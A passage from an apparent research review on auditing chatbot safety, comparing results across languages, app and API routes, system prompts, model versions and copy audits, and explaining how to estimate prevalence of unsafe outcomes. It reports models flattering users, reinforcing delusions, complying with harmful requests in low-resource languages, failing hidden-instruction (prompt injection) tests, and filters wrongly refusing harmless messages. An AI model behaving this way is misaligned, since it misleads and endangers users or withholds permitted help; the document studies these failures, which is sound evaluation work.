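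Once they had opened the page, models of different sizes behaved differently. The share of harmful answers from the four commercial models rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. For the four smallest models it fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but this may be because they understood fewer of the requests. In a separate test, they could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% in the other four languages. Refusals made up 70% of their harmless answers in English and between 23% and 61% in the other languages, and failed attempts accounted for most of the difference. A language model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and nobody checked the results.

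Nawal and colleagues checked the harmfulness judge against native speakers in three languages. The judge gave the same score as the native speaker for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The team had no native speakers for the four low-resource languages, where the judge was probably least reliable.

### Language, dialect and country

An audit in English covers only the kind of English in its prompts. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A lack of English data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since English is the best-resourced language.

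What counts as harmful can differ between countries even when the language is the same. In the joint exercise, Canadian testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A French-language audit based on a Canadian bill might likewise need different goals for Senegal or Belgium.

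Choi and colleagues wrote separate attacks for ten countries, each in one local language. Across ten leading models, 34.5% of the attacks written for the United States succeeded, compared with 57.0% of those written for the United Arab Emirates. The difference could be because the models are less safe in Arabic, or because the local harms or attacks were harder to recognise. With only one country per language, the study can't separate these explanations. Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

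### When to expect a small gap

Most products in the Canadian audit failed about as often in French as in English. But the audit ran only 30 trials per language for each configuration, so chance alone can create or hide a sizeable gap. A product that fails half the time in both languages would show a difference of about 10 points on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect one language with a 20% error rate when the others have a 10% rate, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

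Still, given these mechanisms, we would expect a small gap between French and English in many products. Both languages have plenty of training text, and developers who do safety training beyond English are likely to include French. A large commercial model can understand and answer requests equally well in both. The auditors also used the same goals in both languages, so the audit could cover few local harms.

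Results can differ widely even between these two languages on some products, as they did on Voxtral. In Choi and colleagues' study, 3.1% of the American attacks succeeded against Grok 4.20, compared with 34.4% of the French ones, though the attacks also differed. So a small gap between languages in one product is not good evidence of a small gap in another.

Results in French and English are even less useful as a guide to poorly resourced languages. However many trials an auditor runs in well-resourced languages, they provide no data on what happens when training text is scarce. Nawal and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed once in 60 trials through the API in the Canadian audit. It opened the linked page for 21% of harmful requests in English and 24% in Chinese, but 77% in Igbo. That result doesn't depend on a judge, because the software records whether the model opened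 the page.

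## Product settings, access routes and versions

Claude Haiku 4.5 can also behave differently in a single language, depending on how people reach it. Wang and colleagues gave it 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes, with the writer in the right in one post and in the wrong in the other. Haiku sided with the writer in both posts in 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% in the Claude app. An auditor who tested only the API would have greatly underestimated how much the app flatters its users.

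An app and an API can differ in many parts of their configuration at once. Researchers have measured the effects of some parts separately. They have studied others only by comparing whole products, and have not tested the rest.

### What each setting can change

An auditor can study the effect of a system prompt by adding one to API requests and changing nothing else. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, about half with an added system prompt. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, which had 106 basic scenarios and 22 safety criteria. One language model played the teenager and another judged the answers.

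The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. Most scenarios had several versions. For example, the teenager might accept a refusal in one and keep pressing in another. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version, so these rates are higher than the share of single conversations that went wrong.

The table gives failure rates for four models, calculated from the paper's counts. One model appears at two reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

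| Model and reasoning setting | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 52% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3, default | 52% | 40% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 40% | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra high | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 14% | 10% |

Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3 did equally badly without the prompt, but with it MiniMax failed almost twice as often as Grok. A test without the prompt would not have shown this difference to a company choosing a model for a service for teenagers. Muse Spark did better with more reasoning, both with and without the prompt, but results for one model don't show that reasoning makes models safer in general.

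The prompt's effect also depended on the harm. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The prompt explicitly warned against emotional dependence, and it is probably easier to get a model to avoid a behaviour than to detect indirect signs of risk.

A product can add such a prompt only for users known or estimated to be teenagers. None of the four products in the Canadian audit verified age at sign-up, so a teenager who gives a false birth date may get the adult configuration. The prompt also combined the user's age with safety instructions, so we can't tell how much the age alone would change a chatbot's responses.

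Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each word. Wang and colleagues varied them for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy. The amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons, but turning reasoning on raised Haiku's accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, from about 88% to 92%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence about audits that count the worst of many attempts. In those audits, more varied answers make an unsafe one more likely.

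A filter can lower the failure rate without any change to the model, as Meta AI's did in the Canadian audit. Some products also have a router, software that decides which model answers a message. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found no indication that this happens through the API.

This kind of routing affects the conversations that safety auditors care about. Suppose the usual model fails in 40% of sensitive conversations, a more careful model fails in 5%, and the router sends four out of five sensitive conversations to the careful one. The product then fails in 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%, of sensitive conversations, while an API test of the usual model would give a failure rate of 40%.

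The subscription tier can determine which model a person gets. In the Canadian audit, free ChatGPT accounts mostly got GPT-5.3-mini, while Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts on which they could select GPT 5.3 Instant or GPT 5.4 Thinking. The two teams therefore tested different models under the name "ChatGPT". Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between accounts on the same tier, but did not compare tiers.

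Auditors often turn memory off so that one trial can't affect the next. This makes trials easier to repeat, but regular users may have months of earlier conversations in memory. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain API calls and real users' personalised ChatGPT and Gemini sessions gave different answers to identical prompts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that memory may help to reinforce delusions, but it could not test this because it used ChatGPT's temporary chats.

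Tools create risks that a chat-only test can't detect, because a model with tools reads material that strangers wrote and can act on it. GPT-5.4 did well on AgentHarm but failed every time on AgentDojo, which tests models with hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues turned tools off in ChatGPT and Claude but couldn't turn off web search in Gemini, so they asked it not to search.

There is less evidence about differences between regions. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbot apps 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain and judged 28 of the 300 answers (9.3%) unsafe or potentially unsafe. They collected one answer per question from each app, in one Chinese city, over five days in July 2026. Wang and colleagues likewise sent every request from a single network. Neither study can show whether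 users elsewhere would have received different answers.

### The same conversations through the API and the app

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT's API and app in conversations about conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience. The researchers tried 14 opening messages on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both routes, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2, a model from another company, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. For the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

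Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation for four negative behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, and an answer could contain several. The table gives the human graders' average score per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

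| Model and route | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Its score for negative behaviour was nearly twice as high, and it almost never suggested outside help. The 5.3-point gap in negative behaviour has a standard error of about 2.0 if we treat the conversations as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

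The direction reversed for ChatGPT-5, and the app did slightly worse. The gap in negative behaviour is only 0.3 points (standard error about 0.8), which is no evidence of a real difference. The gap in positive behaviour is larger, at 1.8 points (standard error about 1.0), but could still be due to chance.

Negative behaviour fell with ChatGPT-5 on both access routes, by a factor of 6.5 through the API but only 3.3 in the app. Someone who relied on the API results alone would have overstated the benefit to app users.

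The difference between the app and API versions of ChatGPT-4o also depended on the length of the conversation. The API version reinforced delusions and escalated from the start, while the app began more cautiously and got worse. After about turn 15, they differed little. A test of only five turns would have made the app look much safer than the API.

OpenAI's documentation describes the API version of ChatGPT-5 as the one currently used in ChatGPT. If so, the differences must come from something else, such as the system prompt, filters or routing, but outsiders can't tell which. The study is also small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and route. The human graders agreed only moderately (their scores for positive and negative behaviour correlated at 0.52), though the main pattern was the same with either grader's scores.

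Wang and colleagues compared the two routes on a larger scale. Between March and May 2026, they ran nine benchmarks five times on seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, matching each app to an API model by name. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Seven of the nine benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and none contains requests for dangerous help.

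The other two benchmarks are closer to safety. On BBQ, the API versions were about 2 points more accurate. The test of flattery, which uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, had the largest gap, at 12 points. Six of the seven systems flattered more in the app, and the seventh, GPT 5.3 Instant, showed no significant difference. The average gap over the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points. The access route may therefore matter more for how a chatbot treats its users than for how accurately it answers, though one test of flattery is not enough to establish that.

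Wang and colleagues also compared how the two routes rank the systems. The average rank correlation over the nine benchmarks was 0.52, with 0.46 for bias and 0.50 for flattery. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

The rankings were least stable where the systems had similar scores. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On a factual test with scores from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. The same probably applies to safety tests, so a very large difference between two products is more likely to hold in both the API and the app than a difference of a few points.

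### Version drift

Version drift is a change in a product's behaviour when the company updates its model or settings, with or without an announcement. API users can often limit drift by requesting a dated version, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. Requesting a name like gpt-5.3-chat-latest doesn't limit it, because the company can change which model the name refers to. App users normally can't choose a dated version.

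*LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides the clearest example of results changing while the API model's name stayed the same. Its opening messages came from SpiralBench, an automated benchmark that had tested the same two API models in August 2025, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT-5. The researchers compared those results with their own from early October, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but far more positive than negative in October.

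Results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the change in ChatGPT-5's results. The update seems to have made ChatGPT-5 safer, which means an old result can understate a product's current safety as well as overstate it.

The researchers go further than their data support when they conclude that such changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". One of the two models was stable, and the two still differed greatly in the October tests. But an auditor can't know in advance which models will stay the same.

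An announced update can improve one behaviour and worsen another, as with Gemini in the Canadian audit. Wang and colleagues compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 through the API, with reasoning switched off in the newer model. The newer model sided with the writer both times in 18% of pairs, down from 32%, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower on BBQ and 6.6 points lower on a test of common sense. An auditor who retested only flattery after the update would have missed these declines.

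### Several products on one model

Companies can build very different products on one model. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested eight configurations through their public apps. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, some with only suicidal thoughts and some with a plan, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.4 flagged each instance of nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people.

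Three of the configurations were characters on Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities. All three ran on the same model, PipQueak 2.

| Configuration | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
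| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The choice of character made little difference to the overall rate. One possible reason is that the shared model and app matter more than the character. Another is that a threshold of five instances is too low to distinguish products that nearly always exceed it. When the simulated user had a plan, "Best Friend" averaged 21.2 harmful instances per conversation and "Therapist" 17.9, so the character may have had some effect. Liao and colleagues chose the three characters to differ from one another, and Character.AI hosts tens of millions, so the results may not apply to the rest.

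Liao and colleagues describe the harm from companion apps as structural, but say their data can't separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design. The companion apps ran on different models from the general chatbots, so the models could explain the gap between the groups. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, did about as badly as the companions, which is another reason to doubt that companion design fully explains the results. Six experts approved the definitions in the scoring guide, but their approval doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly.

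### Copy audits

When auditors can't run large numbers of tests on a product, they can try to rebuild it. In a copy audit, they find out which model the product uses, obtain the product's system prompt, and run the model with that prompt through the API. They can then send the copy thousands of requests automatically.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out when it is reasonable to test a copy of a chatbot instead of the original. Auditors should know the underlying model and the system prompt, and have access to the model through an API. Without these, the copy is unlikely to behave like the original. If the product has other safeguards that the auditors can't reproduce, the copy may still be useful, but not for judging anything those safeguards are meant to prevent.

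Their main example is Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy. It ran on a publicly available model, and its system prompt seemed obtainable, so it was a good candidate for copying. But Khanmigo used a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one would make mistakes that the real product avoids, and auditors should ignore those. For the same reason, a copy without the original's safety filter can't show how often the product fails on harmful requests. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is harder to copy because Amazon built it on a custom model and connected it to its catalogue. Harvey and colleagues typed their questions into the real app for their main audit.

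Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of five chat apps' system prompts to API requests, which in effect partly reproduced the apps. The table shows how often each system sided with the writer in both posts of a pair.

| System | API | API with copied prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
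| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

When the API models were given a circulated copy of the app's prompt, only GPT 5.4 Thinking came close to matching its app. Opus flattered more in the app than through the API, but the copied prompt made it flatter less. For Gemini, the copied prompt moved the result in the app's direction but far past it. Across all nine benchmarks, the average absolute gap between the API and the app barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Outside auditors usually have nothing better than such circulated prompts.

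Harvey and colleagues recommend checking a copy against the real product with a small manual test, but such a test can easily miss important differences. If the copy and the product give equally safe answers to all 20 prompts in a test, they could still disagree on up to 14% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. Matching failure rates are even weaker evidence, because a copy and a product that each fail on 20% of requests could fail on entirely different ones, and so disagree on 40%. The test also needs to include harmful requests, because a missing filter may make no difference to ordinary ones.

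A copy of a product's setup is more reliable for studying the effect of one part than for measuring how the whole product behaves. Mock and colleagues wrote their own approximation of a teen-aware prompt, based partly on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, because many companies keep their real prompts secret. Their results are good evidence of what adding that prompt does to a model, but they are not an estimate of how often ChatGPT or any other app fails teenagers.

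### Testing the API or the app

Tests through an API are cheap and fast, as the Canadian audit showed. When testing apps, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems, and they warn that terms of service may restrict automated testing. Large app tests are still possible, as Liao and colleagues showed with 960 conversations.

API results are also slightly easier to reproduce. Repeated runs in Wang and colleagues' study agreed on 96.9% of items through the API and 94.8% in the apps. The API is the better route for finding out why a result changes, because it lets auditors request a dated model and change one setting at a time.

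Another argument for testing the API is that many other companies build products on it, and an API test is better evidence about those products than a test of the ChatGPT app would be. But those companies usually add their own system prompts and sometimes filters, so few people use the model in the bare form that auditors test. A company's prompt could change the failure rate a great deal, as the teen-aware prompt did.

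An API result is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the harm from an app that uses the same model. For ChatGPT-4o, the API result is a worst case for the app, at least early in a conversation. This is not true of most of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested for flattery. A company may write an app's system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier as well as safer, and some of what it adds could make certain harms more likely.

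For claims about an app's users, a fairly small app test can be better evidence than a huge API test. If a product fails in 30 of 100 independent app trials, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The API and the app differed on flattery by more than that, 12 points on average, and running more API trials would not reduce that difference.

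## Prevalence: what it is and what is lost without it

Even a faultless test of an app gives only a failure rate for the auditor's own trials. Prevalence describes real use instead. If the units are real messages, conversations or users, then

prevalence = units with at least one unsafe outcome in the period / all units in the period

A prevalence figure means little without its unit, its period and its threshold of severity.

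### How the figure depends on unit, period and severity

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Over four weeks each user has ten conversations, and the chatbot sends ten messages in each. Sixty of its messages are unsafe, and they fall in 30 conversations with 12 users. Six of the 60 are severe, two in each of three conversations, each with a different user.

| Unit | Total | Any unsafe message | Severe messages only |
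|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Users | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

All six percentages are correct, but the largest is 200 times the smallest, so the company could truthfully report the lowest and a critic could truthfully report the highest.

The period matters most when the unit is the user. If use is steady, the shares of messages and conversations that are unsafe will be about the same in one week as in four. The share of users affected grows with the length of the period, because one unsafe message is enough to count a user as affected. If six of the 1,000 users receive an unsafe message in a typical week, the weekly prevalence is 0.6%, half the four-week figure.

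Analysts can also narrow the denominator to the people or conversations at risk. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose phrasing every question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is who or what is at risk, O is what exposes them to the harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period. In their main example, the denominator is conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count how many of these conversations per calendar year include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

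Prevalence can depend heavily on which conversations are in the denominator. Suppose ten of the 10,000 conversations in the invented example were about self-harm, and the three with severe outcomes were among those ten. Severe outcomes would then occur in 0.03% of all conversations but 30% of those about self-harm.

### What people confuse with prevalence

A failure rate is the share of test trials in which the product fails, so it rises when the auditor picks harder requests. Prevalence rises when users make more of the requests that the product handles badly, even if the product stays the same.

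In epidemiology, incidence counts only new cases. If six of 1,000 users receive an unsafe message in the fourth week, but only two of them for the first time, that week's prevalence is 0.6% and its incidence is about 0.2%. Writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), sometimes does so.

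A count of reported incidents has no denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it mixes how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often use leads to harm. They searched the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, for cases that fitted their question about self-harm. The count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

The apparent increase, at least 5,000-fold in a year, depends on a 2025 figure that came from only 12 database entries. Three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and those three probably explain nearly all of the increase. Another three were reports of safety tests, so a count that was supposed to describe real conversations included audit results.

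Prevalence also differs from the harm people suffer. Many people ignore the unsafe answers they receive, but one person who acts on such an answer may die. Two products with the same prevalence can therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

### Exposure times failure rate

Exposure is how often a kind of request occurs in real use. If every conversation belongs to exactly one kind k, then

prevalence = Σ e(k) × f(k)

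Here e(k) is the share of all conversations that are of kind k, and f(k) is the probability that such a conversation has an unsafe outcome. This is the earlier formula for the failure rate under the real mix, with harmless conversations included. An audit estimates f(k) for the kinds of request it tests but gives no information about e(k).

In the invented example below, an auditor tests two products on three harm categories. The exposure figures are requests per 100,000 conversations, and no conversation contains more than one such request.

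| Category | Exposure | A: failure rate | A: unsafe outcomes | B: failure rate | B: unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 10 | 60% | 6 | 10% | 1 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 5% | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| Harassment | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 20% | 10 |
| Equal-weight average, or total | 260 | 23.3% | 18.5 | 16.7% | 51 |

Product B produces almost three times as many unsafe outcomes as product A, but product A looks worse in the audit. The audit average weights the three categories equally, although self-harm makes up 77% of the real requests in them.

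These totals assume that real requests fail as often as test requests in the same category. If both products failed only a tenth as often with real users, who are usually less persistent than a simulated attacker, the totals would fall to 1.85 and 5.1, and B would still be worse. The ranking could change if the error differs between products. For example, A may have learned to recognise blunt requests like the auditor's, while real users tend to hint at what they mean. If A failed in 25% of real conversations about self-harm instead of 5%, its total would rise to 58.5, making it worse than B. The order reverses once A's failure rate in those conversations passes about 21%.

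The example also assumes that the other 99,740 conversations never go wrong. If one in a thousand did, each product would have about 100 more unsafe outcomes, which is more than the three tested categories produce. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows that a product can behave badly in ordinary conversations that no launch test covers.

Finally, the two products may differ in how often users raise risky subjects. People who want harmful answers may move to whichever product provides them, and a companion app probably receives more messages about loneliness and self-harm than a coding assistant does. Prevalence therefore depends on a product's users as well as its safeguards, and it can rise even if the product has not become less safe.

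### Why a sample chosen for difficulty has no base rate

Epidemiologists know this problem from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people who have a disease and, for comparison, people who don't. Suppose they recruit 100 of each and find that 80 of the patients smoked, compared with 40 of the others. The odds of having smoked are 80 to 20 among the patients and 40 to 60 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Half the people in the study have the disease only because the researchers recruited equal numbers. They could have got the same results whether the disease affected one person in ten or one in 100,000.

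Auditors who choose requests for their difficulty lose the base rate in the same way. When OpenAI releases a model, it reports results on Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. A model would do badly on its own past failures whether it misbehaved in one real conversation in a hundred or one in a million.

Such a collection can also be misleading about a new model. It can show whether old failures persist, but it isn't designed to include prompts that only the new model handles badly. Williams and colleagues compared predictions based on the Challenging Prompts with what happened in real use after several releases. For types of disallowed content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, these predictions got the direction of the change right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on a representative sample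 of earlier conversations were right 92% of the time for the same types.

A case-control study can still recover the odds ratio. The National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* explains that a sample collected after the outcome can give the same estimate of a relationship between categories as one collected beforehand, if the logistic model, a standard statistical model, is correct. Similarly, hard requests could inflate every product's failure rate without changing the comparison between products, but only if the odds ratio between two products is the same for hard requests as for ordinary ones. An auditor who tests only hard requests cannot check whether it is.

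### An older dispute about hiring audits

Economists had a similar argument in the 1990s about hiring audits, in which researchers send matched black and white testers to apply for the same jobs and compare the results. In 197 such audits in Chicago, only the white tester got the job in 9.6% of cases and only the black tester in 4.5%, according to a table in Heckman (1998), *Detecting Discrimination*. In the remaining 86%, both got the job or, far more often, neither did.

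James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that the discrimination rates found in hiring audits do not measure how much discrimination black workers face. Researchers usually sampled firms from newspaper advertisements, but applicants choose where to apply. Suppose 20% of advertised jobs are at firms that discriminate, but black applicants know which firms these are and send them only 5% of their applications. An audit of randomly chosen advertisements would find discrimination four times as often as these applicants encounter it. Heckman and Siegelman wanted the average taken over applicants instead of firms. An audit of chatbots that gives every harm category equal weight has a similar flaw, because it averages over the auditor's list of harms instead of over users.

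They also argued that a hiring audit can get even the direction of discrimination wrong, depending on how strong the testers' applications are. Neumark explains the reasoning in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. An employer hires anyone whose overall quality passes a threshold, but the application shows only part of that quality. Suppose the unseen part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. A weak applicant passes only if their unseen quality is unusually high, which is more common in the group that varies more. A strong applicant fails only if their unseen quality is unusually low, which is also more common in that group.

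Heckman illustrates this with two groups whose variances are 1 and 2.25. If the applications fall one unit below the threshold, an employer who treats everyone alike would hire 16% of the less varied group and 25% of the other. If they are one unit above it, the employer would hire 84% and 75%. Heckman adds that audits rarely report how strong the applications were.

The same arithmetic can apply to chatbots. Two products can have the same average resistance to pressure even if one resists about equally on every request and the other is strong on some and weak on others. The uneven product fails more often under mild pressure, while the even one fails more often under heavy pressure. An audit with a persistent attacker could therefore rank the uneven product as safer even though it fails more often in ordinary use.

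The economists Stephen Ross and John Yinger, who defended hiring audits, accepted that the average experience of real applicants would be worth knowing. But they pointed out that this average doesn't reflect the effort people make to avoid discrimination. If black applicants stay away from hostile firms, they will meet little discrimination there, but an audit shows what would happen if they applied. Similarly, a chatbot may have a low prevalence of bad advice on self-harm because people in distress have learned not to trust it and so don't ask.

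There is also evidence that the direction of the result can be stable. Pager (2007), in *The Use of Field Experiments*, lists five studies of hiring in which white applicants did between 1.5 and 5 times as well as equally qualified black applicants. That agreement doesn't fully answer Heckman's objection, because testers in these studies tend to be well qualified for the jobs. But in one of the five, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers both stronger and weaker résumés, with randomly assigned names. The National Academies chapter reports that among the weaker résumés, 10% with typically white names and 7.0% with typically black names led to a callback. Among the stronger ones, the figures were 14% and 7.7%. White names had the advantage at both levels, but the gap was about twice as large for the stronger résumés.

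Neumark proposes using this kind of variation to correct the estimate of discrimination. Chatbot auditors could similarly test each product with requests at several levels of difficulty and check whether the products rank in the same order at each level.

### What an audit cannot show without prevalence

Without prevalence, nobody can state the absolute risk. The policy memo by Steel and colleagues describes a fortyfold gap between chatbots in the Canadian audit. In real use, a gap of that size could mean 40 unsafe conversations per million for the worse chatbot and 1 per million for the better one, or it could mean 40 per hundred and 1 per hundred. Either result would count against the worse chatbot, but only the second would be an emergency for most of its users.

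Without prevalence, readers also cannot rank harms by the burden they impose. In the invented example, Product A has its highest failure rate on requests about planning an attack, but self-harm requests produce more unsafe outcomes because people make them 20 times as often. A company trying to reduce the number of unsafe outcomes might start with the wrong category if it looked only at failure rates.

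Without prevalence data, audits also can't show trends in total harm. An audit repeated every year could at best show the change in harm per exposure. Mengesha and colleagues track exposure and harm per exposure separately. They call a problem "escalating" if both are growing, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling. Even a mitigating problem can produce more total harm. If a product's failure rate halves while the number of risky requests triples, unsafe outcomes rise by 50%.

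People may also want to know whether a chatbot makes things better or worse than they would be without it. Someone who gets bad advice about self-harm from a chatbot might otherwise have found worse advice on a forum, called a helpline or spoken to nobody. Prevalence alone cannot answer this, because researchers would also need to estimate what users would have done instead. But a failure rate from hostile trials cannot be compared with the risks of those alternatives.

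Finally, without prevalence, an audit cannot show how many harmless requests a product wrongly refuses for each unsafe outcome it prevents. Suppose product B adds a filter that stops all 51 of its unsafe outcomes per 100,000 conversations but also blocks 1% of the 99,740 conversations outside the three categories. The filter would refuse about 997 harmless requests, or roughly 20 for each unsafe outcome it prevented. If requests in the three categories were a hundred times as common, the same filter would prevent several times as many unsafe outcomes as it caused wrong refusals. An audit of failure rates would give the filter a perfect score in both cases.

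Steel and colleagues defend leaving over-refusal out of their audit by arguing that competition largely corrects it. They say a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't, while a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. This is partly true, since people notice when a chatbot won't help with their homework. But competition is a weaker safeguard for someone who raises a painful subject, is turned away and doesn't try again. In the audit, Meta AI's filter often blocked harmless opening messages, so competition had evidently not removed that problem by mid-2026.

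### When prevalence is the wrong target

Some harms are so severe that their frequency is a poor measure of their importance. In the invented example, product A helps plan six attacks per 100,000 conversations and product B helps plan one. If one such failure is more than 7.5 times as bad as a failure on self-harm or harassment, A does more damage than B, even though its failures are less prevalent overall. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

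This is an objection to treating all unsafe outcomes as equal, and adding a severity weight s(k) to the formula meets it:

expected harm = Σ e(k) × f(k) × s(k)

For catastrophic misuse, exposure is still part of the formula, but it may be impossible to estimate because serious attempts are too rare to measure well and attackers adapt. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others may copy it, so last year's exposure is a poor guide to next year's. It then makes sense to measure how often and how easily a skilled attacker succeeds. Williams and colleagues, who want better estimates of prevalence, still call traditional tests "crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks".

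Steel and colleagues describe a case that shows how little one severe event affects a prevalence figure. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to refer it to the police, but the company's leaders decided that it did not meet their threshold for referral. One account among some 900 million weekly users changes a prevalence by about one part in a billion. The failure may also have been more in OpenAI's response than in what ChatGPT wrote, and neither prevalence nor an audit's failure rate would measure that.

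Prevalence can also be the wrong measure of whether a company has met its duties to individual users. Canada's Bill C-34 would impose duties to act responsibly and to protect children. A company that neglected a small group could still report a low overall prevalence. If 1% of users write in a language in which unsafe outcomes are ten times as common, overall prevalence is only 9% higher than if the rates were equal. An audit in that language could expose the problem even if nobody knew how many users wrote in it.

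This argument is sound but incomplete, because frequency still matters. No chatbot that answers questions can have a failure rate of zero under every attack, so a regulator has to decide which precautions are reasonable. That depends partly on how many people a precaution would protect and how many harmless requests it would block. A targeted audit may be enough to show that a company has left teenagers without a basic safeguard, but the regulator would need the prevalence among teenagers to find out how many have received unsafe answers as a result.

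## How the prevalence of unsafe outcomes is estimated

Prevalence is the share of real messages, conversations or users with an unsafe outcome. The most direct way to estimate it is to judge a random sample of real conversations. This requires no reweighting, because each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as in real use. But unsafe outcomes are rare, so the sample has to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Few organisations can pay people to read that many conversations, so a language model usually judges them, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the conversations that are actually unsafe.

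### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe ones that it passes. Researchers who know both can correct the flagged rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

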